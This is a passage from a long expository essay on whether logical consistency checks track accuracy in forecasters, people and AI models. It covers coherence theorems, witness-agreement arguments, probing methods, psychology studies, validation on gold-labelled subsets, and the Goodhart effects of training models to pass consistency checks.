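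Larger sets of forecasts work similarly. If we treat each set of forecasts as a point in space, the coherent ones fill the region spanned by the possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent point to the nearest point of that region brings it closer to every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared error, and the philosopher James Joyce (not the Joyce of the malware study) later used similar reasoning to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Predd and colleagues extended de Finetti's result to other proper scoring rules, using a different measure of distance for each. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) shows that the continuity requirement can be weakened.

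The guaranteed improvement is often small. When Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on events and their opposites, s² averaged 0.047. Making those pairs coherent in this way would have improved the Brier score by about 0.012, whatever the outcomes.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a coherent forecaster is always more accurate than an incoherent one. On a dry day, the coherent desert forecaster from earlier has a total squared error of 1.62. An incoherent forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.2 and no rain a probability of 0.9 would have an error of 0.05.

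*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people and other reasoners with limited resources often have to give up some coherence to become more accurate. One of its examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A simple method goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and picks the city that wins on the first clue where they differ. A more careful method continues until one city is two clues ahead. Here are three cities' scores on five clues:

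| | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Clue 3 | Clue 4 | Clue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful method puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which can't all be right. The simple method gives a consistent order of C, B, A. If the true order is A, B, C, the careful method gets two of its three judgements right and the simple one gets none. If the true order is C, B, A, the simple method gets all three right and the careful one gets only one. The paper argues that the careful method is likely to be more accurate overall, but doesn't measure this. The contradiction proves that at least one of the careful method's judgements here is wrong, but it is no reason to prefer the simple method.

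### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten probability checks and fails only the "but" check and the two conditional ones. The conditional check, for example, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5.

A slightly more elaborate forecaster could pass all ten checks. It could treat each base question as an independent coin toss, which gives 0.25 for two events together, 0.75 for at least one of them, and 0.5 for one given the other. It would give any paraphrase or consequence of a question the same probability as the question. Its Brier score on the base questions would be 0.25, no better than the constant forecaster's.

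A forecaster can even pass every check and be as wrong as possible. If the base questions are logically independent, there is a possible world in which every one of them has the opposite of its real answer. A forecaster that gives probabilities of 0 and 1 to match that world is coherent, but its Brier score on the base questions is 1, the worst possible. Where the questions constrain one another, a complete reversal may be impossible, as in the earlier example of Paris becoming a bird, a fish and a lake at the same time. The forecaster could still be coherent by matching one of many other false worlds.

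Yang's theorems about the logical assessment formula are meant to capture this asymmetry, in which low scores are informative and high scores are not. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a bad forecaster can pass a single check by always answering 0.5, but they expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible if the forecaster wasn't designed to pass the checks. But a consistent picture can still be false, so finding out whether forecasters that pass are usually accurate requires comparing their predictions with outcomes.

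### How much an agreement is worth

A passed check can still be evidence, and its strength depends mostly on whether the answers tend to share errors. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-choice questions correctly, its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong choices, and an evaluator asks each question in two phrasings.

If the errors are independent, both answers are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and they agree on the same wrong choice 3% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1). When the answers agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49 / 0.52, or 94%. If the errors are fully shared, the second answer always repeats the first, so the chance stays at 70%.

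Most real cases probably lie in between. In this table, the second answer simply repeats the first on some share of the questions and is independent on the rest:

| Share repeated | How often the answers agree | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 94% |
| 25% | 64% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 78% |
| 75% | 88% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

The more often a model's answers agree, the weaker the evidence each agreement provides that they are correct. If a model is 70% accurate and gives the same answer to both phrasings of a question 88% of the time, such frequent agreement is a sign of shared errors, and each agreement raises confidence in the answer by less than four percentage points.

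Disagreement remains informative however often the second answer repeats the first on other questions. When the two answers differ, the chance that the first is right still falls from 70% to 44%.

The 94% figure also depends on mistakes being spread evenly across the wrong choices. If they all fall on one tempting wrong choice, the two phrasings will agree on it 9% of the time even when their errors are independent, and agreement raises confidence only to 84%.

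### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that they usually use "coherence" to mean that claims support each other, which is different from obeying the laws of probability. In 1946, C. I. Lewis wrote that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, as long as each witness has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses don't need any credibility of their own, because truth would eventually be the only available explanation for their agreement.

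Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson each proved that BonJour was wrong under the standard assumptions. Suppose each witness is equally likely to accuse John whether he is guilty or innocent, and neither witness influences the other. Then the chance that both accuse him is also the same either way, so their agreement can't change the probability of his guilt. Similarly, if a model guesses at four-choice questions, its answers to two phrasings of the same question will sometimes agree, but the answer they agree on still has a 25% chance of being right.

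Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but disputes the lesson people draw from it. One night Poston saw a curious shadow in his young son's room. The boy later said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days afterwards his sister said "Oh, it's a snake". Poston had ignored each event, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. He argues that noticing the agreement can turn the individual reports into evidence. This fairly describes how people come to trust a source, but it relies on some chance that the reports respond to the truth. If there were no snake-like shape in the shadows and the children were only repeating a word from a cartoon, their agreement would not be evidence of a snake.

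Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. This holds even if the claims come from independent witnesses who each have some credibility, and other things are equal.

An example in the spirit of Olsson's proof has two witnesses who name the same culprit. Each of them either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random. The table gives the probability that the person they name is guilty:

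| | 2 suspects | 10 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Before any testimony | 50% | 10% |
| Each witness has a 20% chance of knowing | 69% | 58% |
| Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing | 90% | 93% |

Agreement among witnesses on one suspect out of ten is a bigger coincidence than agreement on one out of two, so some measures rate it as more coherent. But it is less likely to be true when the witnesses are unreliable, and more likely when they are more reliable. A measure that rated the two-suspect case as more coherent would therefore be wrong for the more reliable witnesses. Bovens and Hartmann found a similar reversal between two sets of three claims, even though both sets had the same initial probability.

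Agreement still counts as evidence, since it raised the probability in all four cases. But the results show that we can't use degree of coherence to rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true unless we also know something about the sources. An evaluator comparing two models' consistency scores has the same problem.

Critics have questioned several of the assumptions. Some want to hold more factors equal, but Olsson warns in the Stanford entry that this could make coherence a sign of truth by definition. In Staffan Angere's simulations, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases for almost all of the established measures. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, suggest that coherence may be a sign of reliable sources even if it isn't a sign of truth. They showed this for some measures in a standard case, but Schubert later proved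 that no measure has this property in general.

### Searching for a model's knowledge

Some researchers apply consistency checks to the numbers inside a language model instead of to its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using any gold labels. They attached "yes" and "no" to each question and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity for the two versions. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "no" version. Training minimises:

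(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the negation check from forecasting. The second penalises answers of 0.5 to both versions, which would otherwise pass the check easily. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search. Across six models and ten sets of questions, its answers were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy this formula without tracking truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then 0, the best possible result, although the probe has learned nothing about which answers are right.

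This proof allows the probe to compute anything, but real probes are simple and can find only properties that the model represents simply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they added a fictional character's opinion to the questions, and the probes often detected that opinion instead of the right answer.

The four-point gain suggests that truth, or something close to it, was often a prominent property in the original tests. But Burns and colleagues needed gold labels to discover this. Adding more rules could exclude properties like "mentions an animal", which don't follow the logical links between questions. Excluding the beliefs of a consistent but mistaken person would be much harder, since they follow the same links.

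### Tying the rules to outside facts

An old objection to coherence theories is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and have nothing to do with the world. Most defenders of these theories respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to observation. An evaluator can similarly use rules that compare predictions with known facts. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) treats even a gold label as such a rule, which requires the model's answer for that example to match the label.

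When a prediction contradicts a known fact, the evaluator knows that the prediction is the one that is wrong. A pass can also be stronger evidence that the prediction is right, depending on how many wrong answers the fact excludes. For the model that gets 70% of four-choice questions right, answers that pass are right 78% of the time if the fact excludes one wrong choice, 88% if it excludes two, and 100% if it excludes all three.

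These figures don't depend on how the model's answers to different phrasings are related, but they assume its mistakes are spread evenly. If the model never picks the choices the fact excludes, every answer passes the check and the chance of being right stays at 70%.

Rules can also make each gold label more informative. In the example of 200 questions and their opposites, the answers in each of the 170 consistent pairs were either both right or both wrong, so one gold label settles both. If experts check one answer in each of 20 randomly chosen consistent pairs and find two wrong, the best estimate is that 17 of the 170 pairs are wrong. That adds 34 errors to the 30 already proved, for an error rate of 16%. With only 20 labels, the 95% range is wide, from about 9% to 34%, but without any labels the error rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. A model that answered all 400 questions wrongly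 would pass all 200 consistency checks, but the first gold label would reveal an error.

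## Testing whether a logical score tracks accuracy

Evaluators can also use gold labels to measure how well a logical score tracks accuracy. Because a predictor can be consistent but wrong, they can't prove this relationship in general and have to measure it for each kind of task. Psychologists have measured it in people, with results that seem to conflict. The reasons for the apparent conflict help explain when a logical score is likely to track accuracy.

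### Studies that found no benefit

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) found very little evidence for the common assumption among researchers that incoherence harms people, for example by leading them to accept trades that lose money. One search was for "money pumps". If Ann prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap, a trader can keep selling her swaps until she is broke. None of 107 articles showed this happening to anyone. Another search found 1,036 articles on people who choose one lottery but put a higher price on another, and only four tested whether this cost anyone money. Arkes and his colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 colleagues for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look.

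Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless. In the four lottery experiments, inconsistent participants lost money to traders who exploited them, though most learned to choose consistently. In one experiment, the rate of inconsistent choices fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. A model that doesn't learn from such losses would keep losing money.

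Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared coherence with accuracy for beliefs behind an important decision. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed 133 people at a large economics conference, nearly all of them economists, about prostate cancer and the PSA blood test that screens for it. To measure accuracy, they asked for an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with the disease (the published figure was 17.7%) and of dying from it (2.8%).

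To measure consistency, the interviewer explained that 5% of men in their 50s without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have the cancer. Respondents then estimated the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Bayes' rule fixes the ratio of these two answers:

P(cancer given positive) / P(positive given cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive) = 2.5 / 5 = 1/2

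Answers of 30% and 60% are consistent, and so are 10% and 20%, whatever the true values. The two scores were:

inconsistency = |ln(ratio of the two answers) − ln(1/2)|

inaccuracy = ½ × (|ln(diagnosis estimate / 0.177)| + |ln(death estimate / 0.028)|)

Among the 125 people in the analysis, the correlation between the scores was −0.042. The 24 perfectly consistent respondents had an average inaccuracy of 1.26, which means their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5. Everyone else averaged 0.90, or a factor of about 2.5. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the most consistent quarter was significantly less accurate than the least consistent quarter (an average inaccuracy of 1.26 against 0.77).

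These results count against a strong link in this task. Berg and colleagues calculated that they would have had a 97% chance of detecting a true correlation of 1/3. They could easily have missed a weak link, because the 95% range around their result runs from about −0.22 to 0.13. The two scores also drew on different abilities. An economist could get the ratio right by arithmetic, without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer.

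### Why a real link can go unnoticed

Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) got clearer results with poker in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, which tested 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. In one set of questions, participants estimated how many of 1,000 three-card deals would contain one, two or three suits. The three estimates should add up to 1,000, so the gap from that total measures incoherence, while the distance from the correct numbers measures inaccuracy. The study used six such sets, three about cards and three about coloured balls with the same mathematics.

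Three correct answers are also consistent with each other, so measuring accuracy and consistency on the same answers would automatically create a correlation. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by comparing consistency on one set of answers with accuracy on another, which gave 30 correlations per group. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 cases for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and never significantly negative. Controlling for recent poker experience hardly changed the correlations.

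However, consistency was only modestly linked to accuracy. When the researchers measured consistency by comparing answers on matching card and ball questions, the average correlation was 0.28 for novices, 0.06 for occasional players and 0.37 for experts, and only the experts' correlation was clearly above zero.

Zhu and colleagues explain the link with a model in which people judge a probability by recalling or imagining N cases. If M of them show the event, the estimate is:

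(M + 1) / (N + 2)

The added numbers pull the estimate towards one half. For an event with a true probability of 5%, a person will say 35% on average after imagining one case, and 12.5% after imagining ten. The same pull makes the probabilities of three exclusive events add up to 1.33 on average with one case per question, and 1.08 with ten. Imagining more cases therefore improves both accuracy and coherence, even if neither causes the other.

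When the researchers simulated the economists' survey with this model, the underlying correlation was 0.086, and a survey of that size detected it 21% of the time. The survey's result is therefore compatible with a weak positive link. But the simulation doesn't show that this link existed among the economists, because it assumes that people imagine cases in proportion to their true probabilities. An economist who has no idea how common prostate cancer deaths are could imagine many cases and still give an inaccurate estimate.

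Studies can also miss a link between coherence and accuracy if their participants all have similar ability. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared groups that differed widely in ability, including "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Among 67 superforecasters, 40% got this right, compared with 18% of 90 ordinary forecasters and 11% of 186 students. The superforecasters also did best on four similar problems. They differed from the students in education and experience as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coherence.

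More recent studies have found similar results. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) gave people in three forecasting tournaments a questionnaire they had written on the rules of probability. Higher scorers made more accurate forecasts, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure they collected. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

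### Using consistency to find who knows the answer

If consistent people tend to know more, a group's average should become more accurate when their answers get more weight. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, using data from six earlier experiments. In two of them, 58 students judged how likely statements were to be true. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

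Suppose a student answers 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The nearest consistent answers are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, and the distance between the two sets, ι, is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.17. One of the weighting formulas that Collins and colleagues tried is:

weight = e^(−βι)

A higher β penalises inconsistency more. With β = 10, this student gets a weight of 0.18, and a perfectly consistent student gets 1. The group's answer is the weighted average of everyone's corrected answers.

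Weighting reduced the group's average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the other four experiments, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from numbers they had been given, and the reduction was up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula, β and group size, so an evaluator should expect smaller reductions. The turtle result is also partly due to the task, since the correct answers followed from the given numbers by Bayes' rule and correct reasoning therefore had to be consistent. On the moon question, consistency is only a sign of knowledge, because someone can know that it was Armstrong without thinking about probability.

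Consistency was a better sign of accuracy when the related statements were far apart. Students who saw them one after another could make their numbers add up without knowing the answer. This was much harder when the statements were about 60 questions apart, and weighting by consistency then helped more. Language models may behave similarly, as Andrews and Sarkar's model became almost perfectly coherent when it gave all its probabilities in one reply. An evaluator who wants to use consistency as a sign of knowledge should therefore ask related questions separately.

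Consistency on one general-knowledge topic only weakly predicted accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their consistency on the other 59 topics, the gains were small for spaced statements and almost absent for grouped ones. Consistency on some questions better predicted accuracy on others in the turtle task, where every question required the same skill.

Four participants in the turtle experiments were coherent only because they answered 0.5 to everything, and their average error was about 0.25. Under the weighting that penalized incoherence most heavily, groups of 100 sometimes did slightly worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

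### When the better method is less consistent

A more accurate method can also produce more contradictions, as *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues with its example of judging city sizes. Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence* adds that having several methods to choose from can also cause this trade-off. With more methods, there is more likely to be a good one for each problem, but two methods may give clashing answers to similar problems. By the same reasoning, an AI system that sends each question to a suitable specialist model might be more accurate than a single general model and contradict itself more often. Thorstad claims only that the trade-off is common, and the examples don't show how common.

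### How the findings fit together

Differences in what each study's consistency score could detect explain most of the disagreement. In the turtle task, the same skill produced both consistency and accuracy. In the economists' survey, consistency required arithmetic while accuracy required medical knowledge, and a single ratio was a noisy measure of each person's consistency. The poker study had more questions, and careful thought could improve both consistency and accuracy.

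Studies of groups can also find a benefit from consistency where studies of individuals find only a weak link between consistency and accuracy. Suppose that 30 people in a crowd of 100 know that a statement is true and give it a probability of 1, while the other 70 give it 0.4 on average. The crowd's average is 0.58, an error of 0.42. If 60% of those who know are consistent, and 40% of those who don't, the correlation between consistency and knowledge is only 0.18, and most of the consistent people don't know the answer. But averaging only the consistent people reduces the error by 13%, to 0.37.

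The results for models vary at least as much. For language-model forecasters, the correlation between consistency and accuracy ranged from −0.36 to 0.92, depending on the check and the questions. For tumour segmentation, the rank correlation across 20 networks was 0.91 on one task and −0.03 on the other. An evaluator can't safely assume that any of these figures will hold for a new task.

### Testing the score on a gold subset

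Suppose a model answers 5,100 multiple-choice questions in two phrasings each, giving 10,200 answers, and another 1,800 questions in only one phrasing, for a total of 12,000 answers. The rule is that both phrasings of a question have the same right answer, so an answer passes if it matches the answer to the other phrasing and fails if it doesn't.

The evaluator fixes the rule, draws 200 of the 10,200 testable answers at random, and has experts mark them without seeing which ones passed. Experts who knew might judge the failing answers more harshly. Here are the results:

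| | Gold labels | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| Fail | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 152 | 76% |

Accuracy differs by 48 percentage points between passing and failing answers, with a margin of error of about 15, so the score clearly tracks accuracy here. However, 18 of the 48 wrong answers still passed. The experts should also mark the partners of some failing answers. If both answers in a pair are right, the two phrasings don't mean the same thing and the rule needs correcting.

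Of the 10,000 unlabelled answers, 80% pass. Let q be this share, let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of passing and failing gold answers, and let n₁ and n₂ be their numbers. Then:

estimated accuracy = q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₂ = 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.784

margin of error = 1.96 × √(q²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + (1 − q)²a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂) = 0.050

The estimate is 78%, give or take about 5 points, compared with 76%, give or take about 6, from the gold subset alone. It is higher because 25% of the gold answers failed, compared with 20% of the rest. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it isn't alarming, but a much larger one would suggest that the sample wasn't random.

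The score improves precision only slightly. A plain random sample would need about 260 labels to reach the same margin, about 60 more than with the score. The score is more useful for finding mistakes. Experts reviewing the 2,000 unlabelled answers that failed would expect to find about 60 errors in every 100, compared with about 22 in every 100 answers picked at random.

The evaluator should then repeat the comparison at each level of difficulty. The levels have to come from something other than the model's own results, such as expert ratings made in advance. The same 200 answers might divide like this:

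| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 126 of 135 right (93%) | 5 of 10 right (50%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 15 right (40%) | 15 of 40 right (38%) |

Passing is a good sign that an answer to an easy question is correct, but it means almost nothing on hard questions, perhaps because the model makes the same mistake in both phrasings. Much of the overall 48-point difference in accuracy exists because easy questions pass more often. Only 15 hard answers passed, so the margin of error on the hard-question difference is about 29 points, and the evaluator would need more labels for hard questions before drawing a conclusion.

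A score that identifies one model's mistakes may still rank several models wrongly, so choosing between models requires a further test. The evaluator can have every model answer the same gold questions, rank the models by accuracy and by logical score, and calculate the rank correlation. Using the same questions reduces the margin of error. Suppose that model A gets 20 of the 200 questions right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 10 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. On two separate sets of 200 questions, the margin would be about 8 points. Even 200 shared labels may therefore not settle which of two similar models is more accurate, and in that case a logical score that ranks them differently isn't necessarily wrong.

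### When the result stops holding

The estimate assumes that passing and failing answers are as accurate in the new data as in the gold subset. Suppose the next batch contains only hard questions like those in the table. About 27% of its answers would pass. Using the overall accuracy rates of 88% for passing answers and 40% for failing ones, we would estimate an accuracy of 53%, but the true figure would be about 38%. The lower pass rate shows that something has changed, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how far accuracy has fallen. About 100 gold labels from the new batch would normally be enough to detect an error this large.

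A comparison of only a few models is unreliable. FutureSearch, which benchmarks AI forecasting agents, reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy for nine agents. That is strong evidence of some link, but the 95% range is about 0.4 to 0.97. If the correlation were 0.4, the more consistent of two agents would often be the less accurate one.

Correlations also shrink when the models are all about equally good. Let r be the correlation in a varied group, and suppose that a narrower group has only a fraction u of its spread in ability. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrower group is:

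ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.6 between score and accuracy falls to 0.35 when the spread in the models' accuracy halves. A score that separates good models from bad ones may therefore be little help to a developer choosing between five versions of the same model. Evaluators should validate the score on models that are as similar to each other as the ones they will use it to compare.

A logical score can seem to track accuracy because both measures are calculated partly from the same numbers. Zhu and colleagues showed this with an earlier study in which 35 students forecast the 1989 World Snooker Championship. On two of the study's three measures of consistency, the students' scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 and 0.39. When the researchers replaced the forecasts with random numbers, those measures still gave average correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. The third measure gave a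 correlation of 0 for random numbers and 0.39 for the students, so it is better evidence of a real link.

When comparing models, an evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring consistency on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other. Comparing passing and failing answers doesn't require this split, because it tests whether a check on an answer predicts that the same answer is correct. The gold labels must still come from a source independent of the rules. If the experts used the rules to decide what was right, the labels would be biased towards answers that pass.

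### What an evaluation report should state

Readers need enough information to judge the rules as well as the model. For the example above, a report could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and its source | Two phrasings of a question have the same answer (hard rule); staff wrote the phrasings and a second person checked each pair |
| Coverage | 10,200 of 12,000 answers (85%) |
| Violations | 1,025 of 5,100 pairs (20%) |
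| Bound on errors | At least 1,025 wrong answers, so at most 90% of the tested answers are right |
| Gold subset | 200 random answers; 88% of passing and 40% of failing answers right; estimated accuracy of the unlabelled tested answers 78%, give or take 5 points |
| Results by difficulty | Passing is informative on easy questions; too few labels to tell on hard ones |

The bound holds only if the rule is correct for every pair, and the accuracy estimate depends on the gold labels and the random sample. A report that uses soft rules should omit the bound and include how often known data violate each rule. It should also include the exact prompts and whether the model received related questions together, since both can change the violation rate.

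The 78% doesn't apply to the 1,800 answers that the rule couldn't test. The questions behind those answers may be harder to rephrase because they are unusual, and the model may do worse on them. Experts would have to mark a separate random sample before the report could give an accuracy for all 12,000 answers.

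## Training or repairing a model to pass the checks

Even if gold labels show that a logical score tracks a model's accuracy, it may stop doing so once a developer tries to raise the score. In the last section's example, answers that matched across two phrasings of a question were right 88% of the time, and the model's overall accuracy was about 78%. If the developer adds code that recognises the second phrasing and repeats the first answer, every answer will pass, but accuracy will still be about 78%. An evaluator who still relies on the 88% figure will wrongly report an improvement of ten points.

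A developer can raise consistency without improving the model, by correcting its outputs afterwards, building rules into it or rewarding consistency in training. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Paleka and colleagues built a corrector called ArbitrageForecaster and tested it with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, it generates a related one, gets the model's forecasts for both, and calculates the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the new probability for the original question. For example, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.45.

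The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster changes the forecast for the original question to about 0.55, roughly midway between the first two forecasts, and the forecast for the first paraphrase to about 0.65, roughly midway between the last two. These still differ by about 0.1. The researchers therefore applied the corrector to its own output, up to four times. For checks on pairs of questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds need 16 forecasts.

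Correcting forecasts with the negation check made them more consistent on negation, and further rounds helped more. The same was true of paraphrase, and using both checks together improved consistency on both. But the forecasts didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

This result is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever happens. The guaranteed gain can be tiny, and it applies to the total score, not to each forecast. For example, changing forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers their total squared error by only 0.005. If the event happens, the squared error for the original question rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, while the error for its opposite falls from 0.36 to 0.3025. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, so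 its accuracy can get worse even when the total score improves.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster says a candidate has a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 0.45. If the ideal forecasts were 0.50 and 0.40, the change improves both. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse. We can't tell from the two numbers which forecast to trust.

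### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues' solution was to use the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers. GPT-5.1 had given written reasons with its forecasts for each test question and the related ones, about seven questions per group on average. A smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group and gave a new probability for every question. The researchers had trained it on earlier questions to minimise:

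0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × inconsistency + 0.34 × squared change from the original forecasts

The Brier score requires known outcomes, so this training used gold labels. On the test questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. The table compares the method with alternatives and with versions that lack one component. It shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are better:

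| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Order of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

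When GPT-5.1 had to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every violation but became less accurate. Training without the consistency penalty improved accuracy about as much as the full method did (the difference isn't significant), while training without the written reasoning lost most of the gain. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from training on real outcomes with the reasoning available. The penalty made the forecasts much more consistent without clearly reducing accuracy, which is useful to anyone acting on several forecasts at once.

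The penalty may also have helped on questions without labels. Training used no outcomes for the opposite questions, but the model's Brier score on them improved by 20%. The researchers measured consistency only on the kinds of rules they had used in training, so it isn't clear whether the model would also do better on other kinds, such as the conditional checks.

### Building a law into the model

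A developer can also design a model that cannot break a particular rule. Hydrologists have tried this with models that predict a river's daily flow from rainfall, temperature and the features of the land that drains into the river, called its catchment. Water is conserved, so the change in the amount stored in a catchment must equal what enters minus what leaves.

Water is always conserved, but the measurements contain errors. Suppose that 100 mm of rain falls on wet ground and 95 mm of it reaches the river, but the rain gauges record only 90 mm. A model that conserves the recorded water can't predict 95 mm of river flow unless it uses water stored earlier. An unconstrained model could learn to correct for the rain that gauges miss in heavy storms.

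Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested whether this problem explains why neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models, which conserve water. They used 530 American catchments and two rainfall datasets that disagree about how much rain fell, so at least one must be biased. Their networks included an LSTM, which carries information forward from day to day, and a version of it that conserves water at every step.

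They measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − Σ(predicted flow − observed flow)² / Σ(observed flow − average flow)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0. These are the median scores:

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Water-conserving LSTM | Traditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

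Requiring the network to conserve water lowered the median by at most 0.01, while the traditional model's median was 0.07 to 0.12 below the LSTM's. *MC-LSTM* (2021), which introduced the water-conserving network, found a similarly small difference (0.726 against 0.737).

Enforcing conservation of mass may reduce accuracy only slightly because the network can send water to stores that never drain into the river, which represent losses such as evaporation. This lets it discard the excess if a dataset overstates the rain, as Frame and colleagues think Daymet does, but it can't add water if the gauges read low. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) kept the conservation law but let the model learn a correction to the rainfall data. The correction added water when recorded rainfall exceeded about 130 mm, which suggests that gauges miss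 some of the heaviest rain, but it improved the predictions only slightly.

More recent evidence suggests that a model can conserve water and still match neural networks. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) repeatedly refined a simple water-conserving model with the help of AI agents. The final version, CaRT⁺, has 35 parameters per catchment. Its median efficiency was 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM. On Australian catchments that Xia hadn't used in development, CaRT⁺ scored 0.778 and the LSTM 0.762. Averages of three LSTMs still scored 0.003 to 0.012 higher than the equivalent CaRT⁺ averages.

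Once water conservation is built into a model, checking for it is no longer a useful test, so an evaluator needs other rules to find the model's mistakes. The same is true of the method that guarantees physically valid drug poses.

### Turning incoherence into a training penalty

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training language models with penalties for incoherent beliefs and choices. The penalty for beliefs is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar used the same score on stock forecasts.

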